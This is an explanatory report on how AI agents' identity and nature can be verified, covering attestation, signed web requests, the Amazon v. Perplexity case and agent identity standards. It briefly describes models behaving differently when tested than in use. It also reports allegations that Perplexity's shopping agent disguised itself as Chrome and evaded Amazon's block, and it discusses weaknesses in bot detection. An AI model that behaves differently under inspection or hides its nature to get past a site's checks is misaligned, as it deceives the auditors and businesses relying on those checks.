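# Verifying the identity and nature of AI systems: attestation and inspection

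## What is being verified, and what counts as proof

Verifying an AI system means using evidence to check claims about which system it is, who runs it, what kind of system it is, and what it does. The need arises at a boundary, which is any point where someone admits or refuses a system, such as a website, a government network, a data centre, a market or a national border. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and makes the claims, and the verifier is whoever checks them. Verifiers use two broad kinds of method, attestation and inspection. An attestation is a signed statement, produced by hardware or software, about what is running on a machine. In an inspection, people examine the system itself, either only by sending it test questions or also by looking inside it, depending on the access they have.

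### An agent at the booking page

In November 2026, a travel reporter described in Afar's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* how they asked Google's Gemini agent to find a nonstop flight from Washington to Cancún. (An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as browsing, buying or running code.) The agent clicked through dozens of screens for 21 minutes, found a $767 fare on JetBlue and stopped at the page for the traveller's details. The reporter typed the details into the chat, and the agent copied them into the form and asked whether to go ahead.

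The airline sees only a form arriving at its server. It may want to know the sender's identity, meaning whose system sent the form, so that somebody answers for a bad booking. It may also want to know the sender's nature, meaning whether it is a person or an AI agent and, if an agent, which model. Finally, it may want to know what the system will do once it is inside a customer's account.

United Airlines had dealt with all of these questions the week before by keeping agents out. Its new website terms of 11 November require written permission for any agent that searches, books or buys, even when a person approves each step, and the airline does not yet work with any outside agents, according to Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*. The reasons given in CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*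 relate to each question. Sharing account credentials with a third party's assistant can expose them, which is a concern about who runs the agent. United argues that federal check-in rules require the traveller's own word that the bags hold nothing banned, so it matters whether a human or an AI ticks the box. Unintended purchases and account changes are concerns about the agent's conduct. United also had a commercial motive. Its chief executive, Scott Kirby, said he did not want "another middleman". Southwest, which sees its interests differently, has opened its flight inventory to ChatGPT users.

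Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. The airline may know for certain that a reputable travel company runs the agent, but the company may have replaced the model behind it last night. If the airline knows the exact model, it still may not know who is running it. Anyone can download the weights of many models (the numbers, often billions, that are set during training and determine the output), so a travel company and a card thief can run identical copies. The same problem arises with laptops. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *RFC 9334*, a general architecture for attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force, that a firm may want only the healthy laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop of a given make.

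Even if the airline can verify both the operator and the model, it may not know what the agent will do. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) argue in *AI Identity* that a credential for what an agent is cannot guarantee its behavior, because the same weights can give different outputs for the same input. An agent can also cause trouble without anyone acting in bad faith. Afar gives the example of an agent that buys a nonrefundable ticket to LAN, which is Lansing, Michigan, for a customer bound for LAX.

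Even "which system is it?" has several answers. Otsuka and colleagues separate the model (the trained weights), the agent (a model plus its standing instructions, tools and credentials), the workload (one running process on one machine) and the delegated identity (the authority that a person or company has granted). At the booking page, the model could be one that thousands of firms use, the agent could be one firm's travel assistant, the workload could be a process that began a minute ago, and the delegated identity could be a customer's permission to spend up to $800. An attacker can hijack the assistant's instructions or steal its credentials without touching the model.

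### Hashes, signatures, certificates and nonces

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a fixed, public procedure computes from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. If a single weight in a file of seven billion model weights changes from 0.0132 to 0.0133, each bit of the hash has an even chance of flipping, so about half of them do. Nobody could tell from the two hashes that the files differ in only one weight.

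A hash reliably identifies an exact file. With an ideal 256-bit hash, an attacker needs around 2^256 attempts to find a second file with the same hash as a given one. A dishonest operator can prepare both files, an innocent one for approval and a bad one for use, and search for any such pair that have the same hash. That takes around 2^128 attempts, which is still far more than anyone can compute.

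The hash doesn't show how the model behaves. The edit to one weight would almost certainly leave the model's answers unchanged, while a few hours of further training might make it book the most expensive fare every time. Both changes produce a mismatch, and nothing in the mismatch shows which kind of change occurred. *Trusted Computing* (Schoen, 2003) makes the same point about ordinary programs, which people can tell apart by their hashes without learning whether they are any good. Every legitimate update also causes a mismatch, so somebody has to keep a list of approved values and add to it with each release. A hash also covers only the data used to compute it, so if the operator rewrites the agent's standing instructions, the hash of the weights stays the same.

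Anyone can copy an approved hash and send it, so the airline also needs to know who sent it. It can use a digital signature for this. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer computes a signature from the private key and the hash of a message, and anyone can check that signature with the public key. A valid signature establishes that a holder of the private key signed exactly this message, but not that the message is true. An operator can edit the weights and still sign "our agent runs the approved weights".

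The airline still has to learn whose public key it has. A certificate is a signed statement that links a public key to a name. The airline checks it with the issuer's own public key, which may rest on another certificate, and so on until the chain reaches a key that the airline already holds and trusts, called a trust anchor. For a web company, the chain usually ends at a certificate authority, an organisation that issues certificates. For a chip, it ends at the manufacturer, which certifies a public key whose private half exists only inside the device. The chain is only as trustworthy as its trust anchor, and the keys also have to be put into the chips securely. Birkholz and colleagues observe that protection at this stage ranges from secure areas within the silicon down to a building with locked doors and limited access.

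A correctly signed statement may be out of date. An operator could record an honest one on Monday, change the model, and send the recording on Tuesday. To prevent this replay, the verifier first sends a nonce, a fresh random number that the other side must include in what it signs. If the right number comes back, the statement was signed after the verifier chose the number. But the model may have been hashed earlier, because a device can collect values when it starts and sign them much later, as Birkholz and colleagues warn. For example, if a machine hashes the approved weights at nine and the operator edits one weight in memory at ten, the machine can still produce a fresh signature at noon over a hash that no longer matches the model, unless something forces a new hash.

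### Attestation, and the objection to it

Remote attestation combines these parts. A protected component in a machine hashes the machine's software to produce a measurement, adds the verifier's nonce, and signs both with a key that a certificate chain links to the manufacturer. The verifier compares the measurement with its list of approved values. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish the verifier, which appraises the evidence, from the relying party, which uses the verdict to decide whether to admit the machine, though one organisation can fill both roles. In their "passport model", the machine obtains a signed verdict once and presents it to many relying parties. In the "background-check model", the relying party collects the evidence from the machine and sends it to the verifier for appraisal.

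It matters which component does the hashing, because a program that measured itself could report anything. In the layered scheme that Birkholz and colleagues describe, code in read-only memory hashes the boot program before starting it. The boot program does the same for the core of the operating system, and the sequence can continue up to an application. Each layer's hash is recorded before that layer runs, in a place where the layer cannot alter it. Makers of AI chips have since built versions of this exchange into their processors.

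The idea comes from personal computing. *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2003) traces it to a 1997 paper by Bill Arbaugh, Dave Farber and Jonathan Smith on starting a machine in a known state. That paper grew out of Arbaugh's work on code signing at the US National Security Agency. The industry alliance now called the Trusted Computing Group, whose members included Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and AMD, wrote the idea into a specification under the name "trusted computing". The specification centred on a small security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which stores a hash of the machine's hardware and software at start-up. The chip releases the keys to protected data only if the machine has started in an approved state. The first TPMs appeared in 2003, and Windows 11 requires one.

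Critics objected that such a chip secures the machine against the person who bought it. Schoen, who worked for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepted that attestation would expose a virus, but objected that it would also expose changes that owners make to their own software on purpose. At the time, some banks' websites required Internet Explorer, and customers who preferred another browser set it to identify itself as Internet Explorer. Attestation would prevent this, so any site with market power could dictate its visitors' software. Stallman, a free software campaigner, called the scheme "treacherous computing" in *Can You Trust Your Computer?* because the machine holds keys that its owner is not allowed to see. In a 2015 postscript, he judged the TPMs of the day harmless because they had failed as a basis for remote attestation. By 2022 he had changed his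 mind, because the newer TPM2 supported remote attestation and Google's attestation service for Android was already making it impossible to run some bank apps on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android.

Schoen's remedy was an "owner override", which would let a physically present owner make the machine attest to software it was not running. A virus could not do this, so attestation would still reveal changes made without the owner's knowledge. Schoen acknowledged that, with the override, nobody could rely on attestation to stop cheating in online games or to trust a calculation on a stranger's computer. According to Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, the member companies resisted the proposal. Another reply to the critics, *tcpa rebuttal*, whose writer disclaimed speaking for IBM, compared condemning the technology for its bad applications with banning encryption because terrorists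 use it.

Letting operators override attestations looks unworkable for AI systems, because an operator could then attest to the approved weights while running others. The operator usually owns or rents the machine, and a verifier who doubts the operator needs a statement that the operator cannot edit. Schoen's worry still applies, because an airline that can demand proof of which agent is calling can also use that proof to turn away a rival's safe agent. United's comments about middlemen suggest that airlines are tempted to do this.

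### Who might be deceiving the verifier

An outsider may impersonate an honest operator, as when a fraudster's agent arrives at the booking page under the name of a well-known travel company. Signatures, certificates and nonces handle this well, because the fraudster doesn't have the company's private key, cannot easily get a certificate in its name, and gains nothing by replaying old messages. Keys can still be stolen or handled carelessly. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys (secret strings that give software access to a service). A valid shared key does not even identify which agent is using it.

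An operator may also lie about its own system. It may pass off an agent as a person at a browser, or run a cheaper model than the one it names, and put a genuine signature on the false statement. The verifier then needs evidence that the operator doesn't control, either attestation under a manufacturer's key or an audit, in which someone other than the developer examines the system against stated criteria. A model card, in which a developer describes a model's training, intended use and test results, is neither. Otsuka and colleagues class it as a disclosure, with no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one described. Attestation is also vulnerable here, because the operator often has physical possession of the machine. Birkholz and colleagues note that this makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may reasonably trust a device on its own premises but not the same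 device on someone else's.

The remaining source of deception is the model, which can mislead a verifier even when every person involved is honest. It may behave differently under inspection than in use, perhaps because the test questions are unlike real ones, or because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, correct or not, that it is being tested. Hashes and attestation cannot detect this, since the right file is running in both settings. They can only help to show that the model in use is the one the auditors examined. Detecting a difference in behaviour requires inspection, and how well that works depends a lot on the auditors' access.

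With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Suppose an agent books the wrong airport once in 10,000 requests. An auditor who sends 1,000 independent requests has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000, or about 10%, of seeing the fault at least once. Sending 30,000 raises that to about 95%. This calculation assumes that the fault is as common in tests as in use, and sending more requests won't help if the fault never appears under test.

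White-box access adds the weights and internal workings, so the auditor can examine more than the model's behavior in the test. The auditor can follow the calculation behind an answer, or alter the model and watch what changes. With both versions of the seven-billion-weight file, an auditor could find the one altered number in minutes, but working out what that number does to a booking is much harder.

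## An AI agent presented as an ordinary browser: Amazon v. Perplexity

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, a company best known for its AI search engine, over the AI agent in Perplexity's web browser, Comet. The optional agent, called the Assistant, can look for goods and buy them on a customer's behalf. Amazon alleges that Perplexity disguised the agent's traffic so that it appeared to Amazon's servers to come from a person using Google Chrome.

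A browser sends a user-agent string with every request, a line of text that gives the browser's name and version. Nobody checks it, so the bank customers in Schoen's example could pass off their browsers as Internet Explorer just by editing this line. Comet runs on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, and sends Chrome's string. Some other Chromium browsers, such as Brave, do the same, partly so that websites treat them normally. The string alone is therefore weak evidence that Perplexity meant to deceive anyone. The dealings between the two companies are better evidence, though much of the account comes from Amazon.

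### From the first warning to the injunction

Amazon says it told Perplexity in November 2024 to keep its purchasing agents out of the store, and that Perplexity agreed to pause them, according to Campbell (2026), in *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. Amazon also says that the agents returned with Comet, and that when it blocked them in August 2025, Perplexity released an update within a day that bypassed the block. The law firm Ropes & Gray, citing the appeals court's opinion rather than relying on Amazon's complaint alone, reports that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Perplexity had an obvious reason to decline, since an honest label would have got its product shut out.

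Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, accusing it of covertly entering customers' accounts and passing off automated activity as human browsing, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). The complaint compared Perplexity to an intruder who uses code instead of a lockpick, according to JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It’s a Victim of AI Lockpicking*. Perplexity published a reply the same day, and Digital Commerce 360 (2025) quotes it as accusing Amazon of "blocking user choice with litigious bullying".

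Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Amazon Wins US Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots*. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, she agreed with Amazon that an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, required permission from both the platform and the account holder.

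She ordered Perplexity to stay out of the protected accounts and destroy its copies of Amazon's data. She refused Perplexity's request that Amazon post a $1 billion bond to cover Perplexity's losses, the trade site PPC Land reports, but suspended the order for a week to allow an appeal. The ban never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then put it on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March.

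### Why the appeals court said that the user was shopping

The appeal depended on how Comet works. Suppose a customer logs into Amazon through Comet and asks the Assistant to find batteries. At login, Amazon's server gives the browser a cookie, a string of characters that the browser sends back with each later request so that the customer stays logged in. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers. AI models there determine the next step, such as typing "AA batteries" into the search box, and send back an instruction. The Assistant carries it out in the browser, the browser requests the next page from Amazon, and the cycle repeats.

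*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity, states that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges remarked that its explanation "articulates the nature of the system most clearly". The brief adds that the customer's password stays on the customer's device. However, the Assistant can read private details such as past purchases whenever the customer, or the Assistant on the customer's instructions, opens a page that displays them.

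On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "access" as entering a computer system and "whoever" as a person. They wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person", however advanced it may be. Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers played an active part by directing the Assistant through a customer's account. The judges replied that Perplexity had not entered Amazon's servers by receiving screenshots and returning instructions, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains. In their view, the customer had entered the servers with the Assistant's help.

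That distinguished the case from *Power Ventures*, in which a company's own systems had caused messages to go out directly on Facebook. The judges also considered that the CFAA is a criminal law, so courts resolve its ambiguities in the defendant's favour. On Amazon's reading, customers might have committed a crime by letting an agent shop for them. The Californian claim failed for the same reason as the federal one, since it too depended on who accessed the system or caused the access.

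Amazon also failed to persuade the judges that it would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), they saw only weak and abstract evidence that the Assistant might miss the best price or product, and Amazon's cybersecurity concerns did not convince them.

The result depends heavily on which computer sends the request. If Perplexity had run the browser in its own data centre, its machines would have connected directly to Amazon's, even if the customer had given the same order and the same models had chosen the same clicks. The judges did not decide whether that design, or an agent under closer control by its developer, would count as access. Wilson Sonsini therefore advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and other companies' websites. The ruling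 gives developers a legal reason to run agents through the customer's browser, where websites have the most trouble detecting them.

### What Amazon can still claim

The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Because they found no access by Perplexity, they did not need to decide whether presenting the Assistant as Chrome was deceptive. They also left open claims in contract and tort (civil wrongs such as trespass), and in a footnote they preserved Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service for users.

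Such claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that collecting publicly available data from a website was not access without authorisation under the CFAA. According to Ropes & Gray, a lower court later found that hiQ, a data company, had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages against hiQ.

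But terms of service bind the customers who accept them. In comments attached to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users, who might now be the ones facing claims from Amazon. He worries that people would have to check for permission before visiting any site. He also sees no easy answer to the opposite worry, that Amazon had made its wishes perfectly clear and the law might reasonably back them.

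On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, according to the legal site FindLaw. The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The accusation matters because the judges had relied on a particular account of which servers communicate with which.

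At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge suggested that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*. On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that the judge had narrowed the suit but let the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. Amazon still has to prove those claims.

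### Whether an agent must say that it is one

Amazon says that a business offering to buy from another business should "operate openly" and accept a refusal. Its spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which deal openly with restaurants and airlines. She was speaking about Muse, a Meta agent that Amazon blocked on 20 September after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the agent. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself, collects account data and appears to store customers' login details. Constantin reports Meta's reply about the login details, that shared details go into secure storage and Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

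Some reasons for disclosure are stronger than those the appeals court did not find persuasive. A thief with a stolen login may use software to shop quickly in somebody else's account. If honest customers' agents are presented as people, the shop must either stop treating signs of automation as a warning of theft or treat honest customers as suspects. When a customer disputes an order, the shop may also need to know whether the customer or an agent chose the wrong item, and whose agent it was. The Ninth Circuit expressly did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in such a case.

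Perplexity argues that such an agent differs from a bot that roams the web for its owner, because it uses the customer's login and acts only at the customer's request. On this view, a person who may shop at Amazon may also choose which tool to shop with. The civil liberties groups are less concerned about Perplexity than about how a win for Amazon would affect other tools. EFF argues that an Amazon win would give companies a veto over how people use public websites, discourage useful software and protect incumbents from competition. Its brief cites ProPublica's 2016 investigation of Amazon's shopping algorithm, among other work. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a separate brief jointly with the American Civil Liberties Union, called the ruling a win for user control and for independent journalism and research.

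Much depends on whether the agent is more like a browser or a delivery company, because a shop might accept any tool its customers use but still ask a worker whom they work for. Perplexity has described its agent both ways. AI Central's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity Over AI Shopping Assistant* quotes the company as writing, "For the last 50 years, software has been a tool, like a wrench," and then saying that software was also becoming labour, "an assistant, an employee, an agent". Perplexity then won its appeal because the judges considered the Assistant a tool.

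The civil liberties groups' case is stronger against a site's power to exclude agents than against a duty for agents to identify themselves. But Amazon wants agents to identify themselves so that it can exclude them. Amazon could use Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard under which agents sign their web requests, to identify which company's agent was calling, but the standard doesn't settle whether Amazon should have to let the agent in.

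Both companies also have money at stake. Amazon earned $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, and Perplexity told the court that AI agents "don't have eyeballs" to see it. Amazon denied that lost advertising was its concern and said its reputation would suffer when customers missed cheaper products or faster delivery, according to Marketing Brew's *What the Perplexity-Amazon lawsuit could mean for digital advertising* (2026). Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and expects to work with outside agents on agreed terms. Perplexity, which investors including Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, recently valued at $20 billion, wants customers to begin their shopping with its product instead of Amazon's. These commercial motives are a reason to discount Amazon's warnings about security and Perplexity's talk of freedom, though they don't make either side's argument wrong.

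### Why the undeclared agent is hard to detect

A website can detect a conventional bot by signs such as a connection from a data centre, missing cookies, or a stripped-down browser with no screen attached. An agent in a customer's own browser shows none of these signs. Its requests come from the customer's home connection and real computer, with a genuine cookie that Amazon issued. This evidence is accurate and identifies the correct account, but it doesn't show whether the customer or the agent chose the last click.

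CAPTCHAs help less than they used to. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, such as picking out the traffic lights in a grid of photographs, that people should find easy and software hard. But an agent that navigates an online shop using screenshots already has to recognise small pictures and labels, which is much of what the puzzle requires. Even a puzzle that no software could solve would prove only that a person was present at that moment, because the customer can log in, solve the puzzle and then hand over to the agent. A site could repeat the test before every purchase, but that would annoy all its human customers.

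Websites also look at behaviour, including typing speed, the path of the cursor and the pauses between clicks. An agent that waits for instructions from a distant server may have a recognisable rhythm, though its developer can disguise it by adding random delays. Human users can also look automated, since a password manager fills in a form instantly and someone who uses a screen reader may never move the cursor.

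The rarer agents are, the larger the share of flagged visitors who are human. Suppose that agents account for 1,000 of a shop's 100,000 visits, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of people. It flags 900 agents and 1,980 people, so more than two-thirds of the visitors it stops are human. Many visits also have no single correct label, because the customer browses and the agent handles the checkout.

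A particular product is easier to detect, because the site's engineers can install it and look for the traces it leaves. Amazon evidently recognised at least some visits by Muse, because it showed a warning to people who had sent Muse to shop. It also said that it had needed new detection systems to filter out Comet's traffic, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. But if Amazon's account of August 2025 is right, one software update was enough to undo such work.

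### United and Delta

United Airlines has taken the route that the Ninth Circuit left open and written its 11 November 2026 ban on unauthorized AI booking agents into its website terms and contract of carriage. Under the contract of carriage, United will cancel without notice any booking that an AI agent makes or changes, but will honour those made before that date, according to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*. The ban covers both agents that work through travel agencies and browser features that act for a customer, according to Colhoun's *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings*. An assistant like Comet's would therefore need United's permission. United still allows ordinary browsers and accessibility tools. An analyst told CBS News that United probably also wants to avoid the cost of a surge in automated flight searches.

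The cancellation clause puts the risk on the traveller, who may not know that the assistant needed permission. United can also enforce it only when it can tell that an agent made the booking. Travel Noire relays a report that United has so far detected relatively few agent reservations, but that count excludes any agents that United mistook for people.

Delta Air Lines and American Airlines, by contrast, have made allowances for AI-assisted transactions. If a traveller uses the same assistant to book one leg of a trip with Delta and the other with United, Delta could accept the booking while United cancels the ticket.

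## Signed web requests and what they prove about an agent

Web Bot Auth, a standard under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), would let an agent identify itself with a digital signature, which is much harder to fake than a user-agent string. Meunier (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, which filters and forwards traffic for many websites, announced two early drafts in May 2025. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the version dated 6 August 2026, is still a working document, and its details may change.

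### One request, step by step

Suppose a travel company's agent requests a list of an airline's flights to Cancún. The company has already generated a private key and a matching public key, and published the public key in a file at a fixed place on its website. The agent adds three headers to its request, which are lines of text sent with it, like the user-agent string. The first header gives the location of the company's public key. The second lists the parts of the request that the agent has signed, the signature's start and expiry times, and a hash of the public key. The third contains the signature, which the agent computes from the signed parts with the private key.

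The airline's server reads the headers and fetches the key file, unless it already has a recent copy. It picks the key with the right hash, reconstructs the signed text from the request it received, and checks the signature against that text. The check fails if anyone altered a signed part in transit. The server also rejects expired signatures. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, and the signature in their sample request lasts just over three hours. If the travel company's website is down and the server has no copy of the key, it should treat the request as unverified, not as a forgery.

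How much the signature protects depends on what the agent signs. An agent can comply with the draft by signing little more than the airline's domain name, but that signature then works for any request to the airline until it expires. Someone who captured the request for the flight list could attach the same signature to a booking. Encryption makes this difficult for an outsider, but not for an intermediary that handles the airline's traffic. Meunier and Major therefore recommend that agents also sign the page address and the method, which tells the server whether the request is fetching data or submitting it. To protect the contents of a form, such as the passenger's name, the agent must also hash them and sign the hash. They left this step optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages.

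The agent can add a nonce to prevent replay, but in this protocol the agent normally picks the nonce, so the airline has to remember which ones it has already seen. The airline can instead send its own nonce and ask for a new signature, which requires an extra exchange of messages. A stolen key is harder to deal with. The travel company can delete the key from its file, but any site with a saved copy will keep accepting the key until that copy expires, which takes up to a day with the settings in the draft's sample file. The protocol gives the company no way to warn those sites sooner.

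### The string that anyone can copy

A user-agent string has none of these protections. With Web Bot Auth, an agent like Comet's could keep Chrome's user-agent string and identify itself in the signature, so compatibility would no longer be a reason not to identify itself.

DataDome, a company that sells bot protection, sent requests to 698,214 reachable websites with a copied string that named the sender as ChatGPT-User, one of OpenAI's agents. According to DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis*, 79.7% of the sites let the request through without a block or a challenge, and 17.8% stopped it. OpenAI publishes the internet addresses that the real agent uses, so the sites could have detected the fake requests.

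DataDome's test doesn't support its conclusion that nearly 80% of websites can't tell a legitimate agent from an attacker posing as one. A site that lets every visitor in because it has only public pages and no reason to block bots counts as a failure. DataDome reports no comparison with requests using an ordinary browser's user-agent string, which would have shown whether the ChatGPT name made any difference. The test also involved no signatures, so it can't show how well sites would check them. DataDome adds that 80% of AI agents don't identify themselves properly, but doesn't say how many agents it examined or how it chose them.

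Impersonation happens in real traffic. DataDome's *Businesses Struggle to Identify AI Agent Traffic* reports 7.9 billion requests from AI agents across its network in January and February 2026. It also reports 16.4 million requests that falsely claimed to come from Meta's agent Meta-externalagent and 7.9 million that falsely claimed to come from ChatGPT-User. If these counts cover the same two months, the fake requests under those two names make up about 0.3% of the total. PerplexityBot had the highest rate, with nearly 2.4% of the requests under its name being fake. DataDome could count only the fake requests it detected, and businesses that pay for bot protection may attract more of them than other businesses do.

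### What a valid signature leaves open

The airline may want to know who operates the agent at its booking page, which particular agent it is, whom it is acting for, and whether that person has permitted this purchase.

A signature proves only that the sender holds a private key whose public half appears at a particular web address. In Meunier and Major's words, it "says nothing about who operates the Agent". It also doesn't show that the agent is harmless or that anyone has authorised the request. The airline has to know from another source that the address belongs to the travel company, which is easy if the company has used the same domain for years. But a fraudster can register a similar-looking domain, publish a key there and sign every request correctly, and an operator that the airline has banned can start again at a new address. Meunier and Major accept these limits because they designed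 the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

A request from the real operator's machines can still be an attack. DataDome describes a case in which someone used ChatGPT's infrastructure for an SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in the text sent to a website. If OpenAI's systems had signed that request, the signature would have been valid.

A signature may also fail to identify the particular agent, because a company can sign for all its agents with one key. Meunier and Major advise operators to use separate keys for agents they want to distinguish, but each operator decides whether to do so. An operator can also replace the model behind a key without affecting the signatures.

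The protocol doesn't cover the customer or the customer's permission. Meunier and Major give the example of Alice, whose agent fetches a page through a browser on a remote machine. The agent and the browser both sign, so the website can confirm that the browser forwarded a request with the agent's signature. But the website can't conclude that Alice's agent authorised the browser to act for it, let alone that Alice did.

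### Identifying the process, the person and the permission

Inside a company, engineers can already identify each running copy of an agent. Many use SPIFFE, an open standard for giving identities to running programs. An issuing service checks properties of a program, such as its machine and cloud account, and gives it a short-lived certificate. If the travel company runs a thousand copies of its assistant, its logs can show which copy made a bad booking. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE as ready for use. But the airline can't inspect the travel company's machines, so it would have to trust that company's issuing service. Many companies haven't got this far even internally. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure of only 21.9% that treat agents as having their own identities.

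Websites can handle permissions by building on OAuth 2.0, the standard behind screens that ask whether an app may use your account. The customer logs in to the airline and approves limited access. The airline then gives the agent a token, a string the agent presents instead of the customer's password. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from NIST, the US standards body, describes newer extensions that would help with agents. One allows much more specific permissions, which could include a spending limit of $800. Another makes a stolen token useless without the agent's private key.

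OAuth works well when one person authorises one agent, but less well if the travel assistant hires a hotel agent, which then passes the payment to another agent. Each agent should receive no more authority than the one before it, and the hotel would need to check the whole chain back to the customer. Otsuka and colleagues found no standard in use for that.

OAuth also needs the website's cooperation. If the airline doesn't offer it to agents, customers can still give agents their passwords, and the airline may then be unable to tell the agent from the customer. NIST considers consumer services harder than corporate ones for this reason. It expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easier one. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is in the early stages of developing ways to tie an agent's credentials to its user.

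Another proposal uses verifiable credentials, which are signed digital statements about a person or organisation that others can check for themselves. Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* describes a plan from Indicio, a company that sells such credentials. In the example, a traveller asks an agent for an aisle seat at no more than $1,500. The agent reasons in the cloud, but the traveller's private key stays on their phone. Before buying, the agent requests a signed mandate from the phone that specifies the amount, the airline and the transaction, so nobody can reuse it for another purchase. The agent could also prove that it is authorised to spend enough for the ticket without revealing the $1,500 limit.

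That would give the airline evidence about both the person and the permission, but most of it is still only planned. Indicio has demonstrated an AI agent that checks a person's digital travel credential before letting them use a language model. It has not yet shown that two agents unfamiliar with each other can identify each other, establish what each may do and complete a purchase at scale. Researchers at Technische Universität Berlin have built a prototype in which agents from different organisations use such credentials to establish trust.

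Even a perfect mandate might not reflect what the traveller wanted. NIST warns that people who face too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without thinking. If the phone instead approves purchases by a fixed rule, the mandate proves only that the purchase met the rule. A rule that only requires the ticket to cost less than $1,500, for example, could approve a ticket to Lansing for someone going to Los Angeles.

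### NIST and the argument over new standards

NIST is trying to turn these pieces into practical guidance. On 5 February 2026, its cybersecurity centre opened a consultation on NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper for a possible project on applying existing identity standards to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The centre has since released a summary of the comments and now takes feedback on a rolling basis, as the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, explains. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies must now use for AI under an executive order of September 2026.)

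NIST wants to build on existing standards. In its August post, which draws on the comments, it argues that many early problems with agents are old ones, such as shared passwords, keys that never expire and access to far more data than the task requires. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, likewise told NIST that agentic AI is an evolution of AI, not a new paradigm, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*.

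Otsuka and colleagues think identity systems for agents need a new design. Human identity depends on a lasting body and a legal person, whereas an operator can copy an agent, reset its memory and change its instructions between checks. A commenter on NIST's post from Hushmesh, a company working on its own alternative, raised a different problem. An organisation that accepts an outside agent also has to rely on the people, keys and infrastructure behind it, and these dependencies accumulate as agents from several organisations work together.

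The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a review of responses to a separate NIST consultation, found a consensus that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Existing standards could already do a lot to address shared passwords and permanent keys. The case for new standards is strongest for long chains of agents across several organisations, where OAuth falls short.

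*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 27 October 2026) sets out ten principles. They include giving each agent an identity separate from its user's, keeping its access minimal and temporary, and recording its actions in a log the agent can't alter, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten. It plans demonstrations in corporate and consumer settings, followed by a practice guide.

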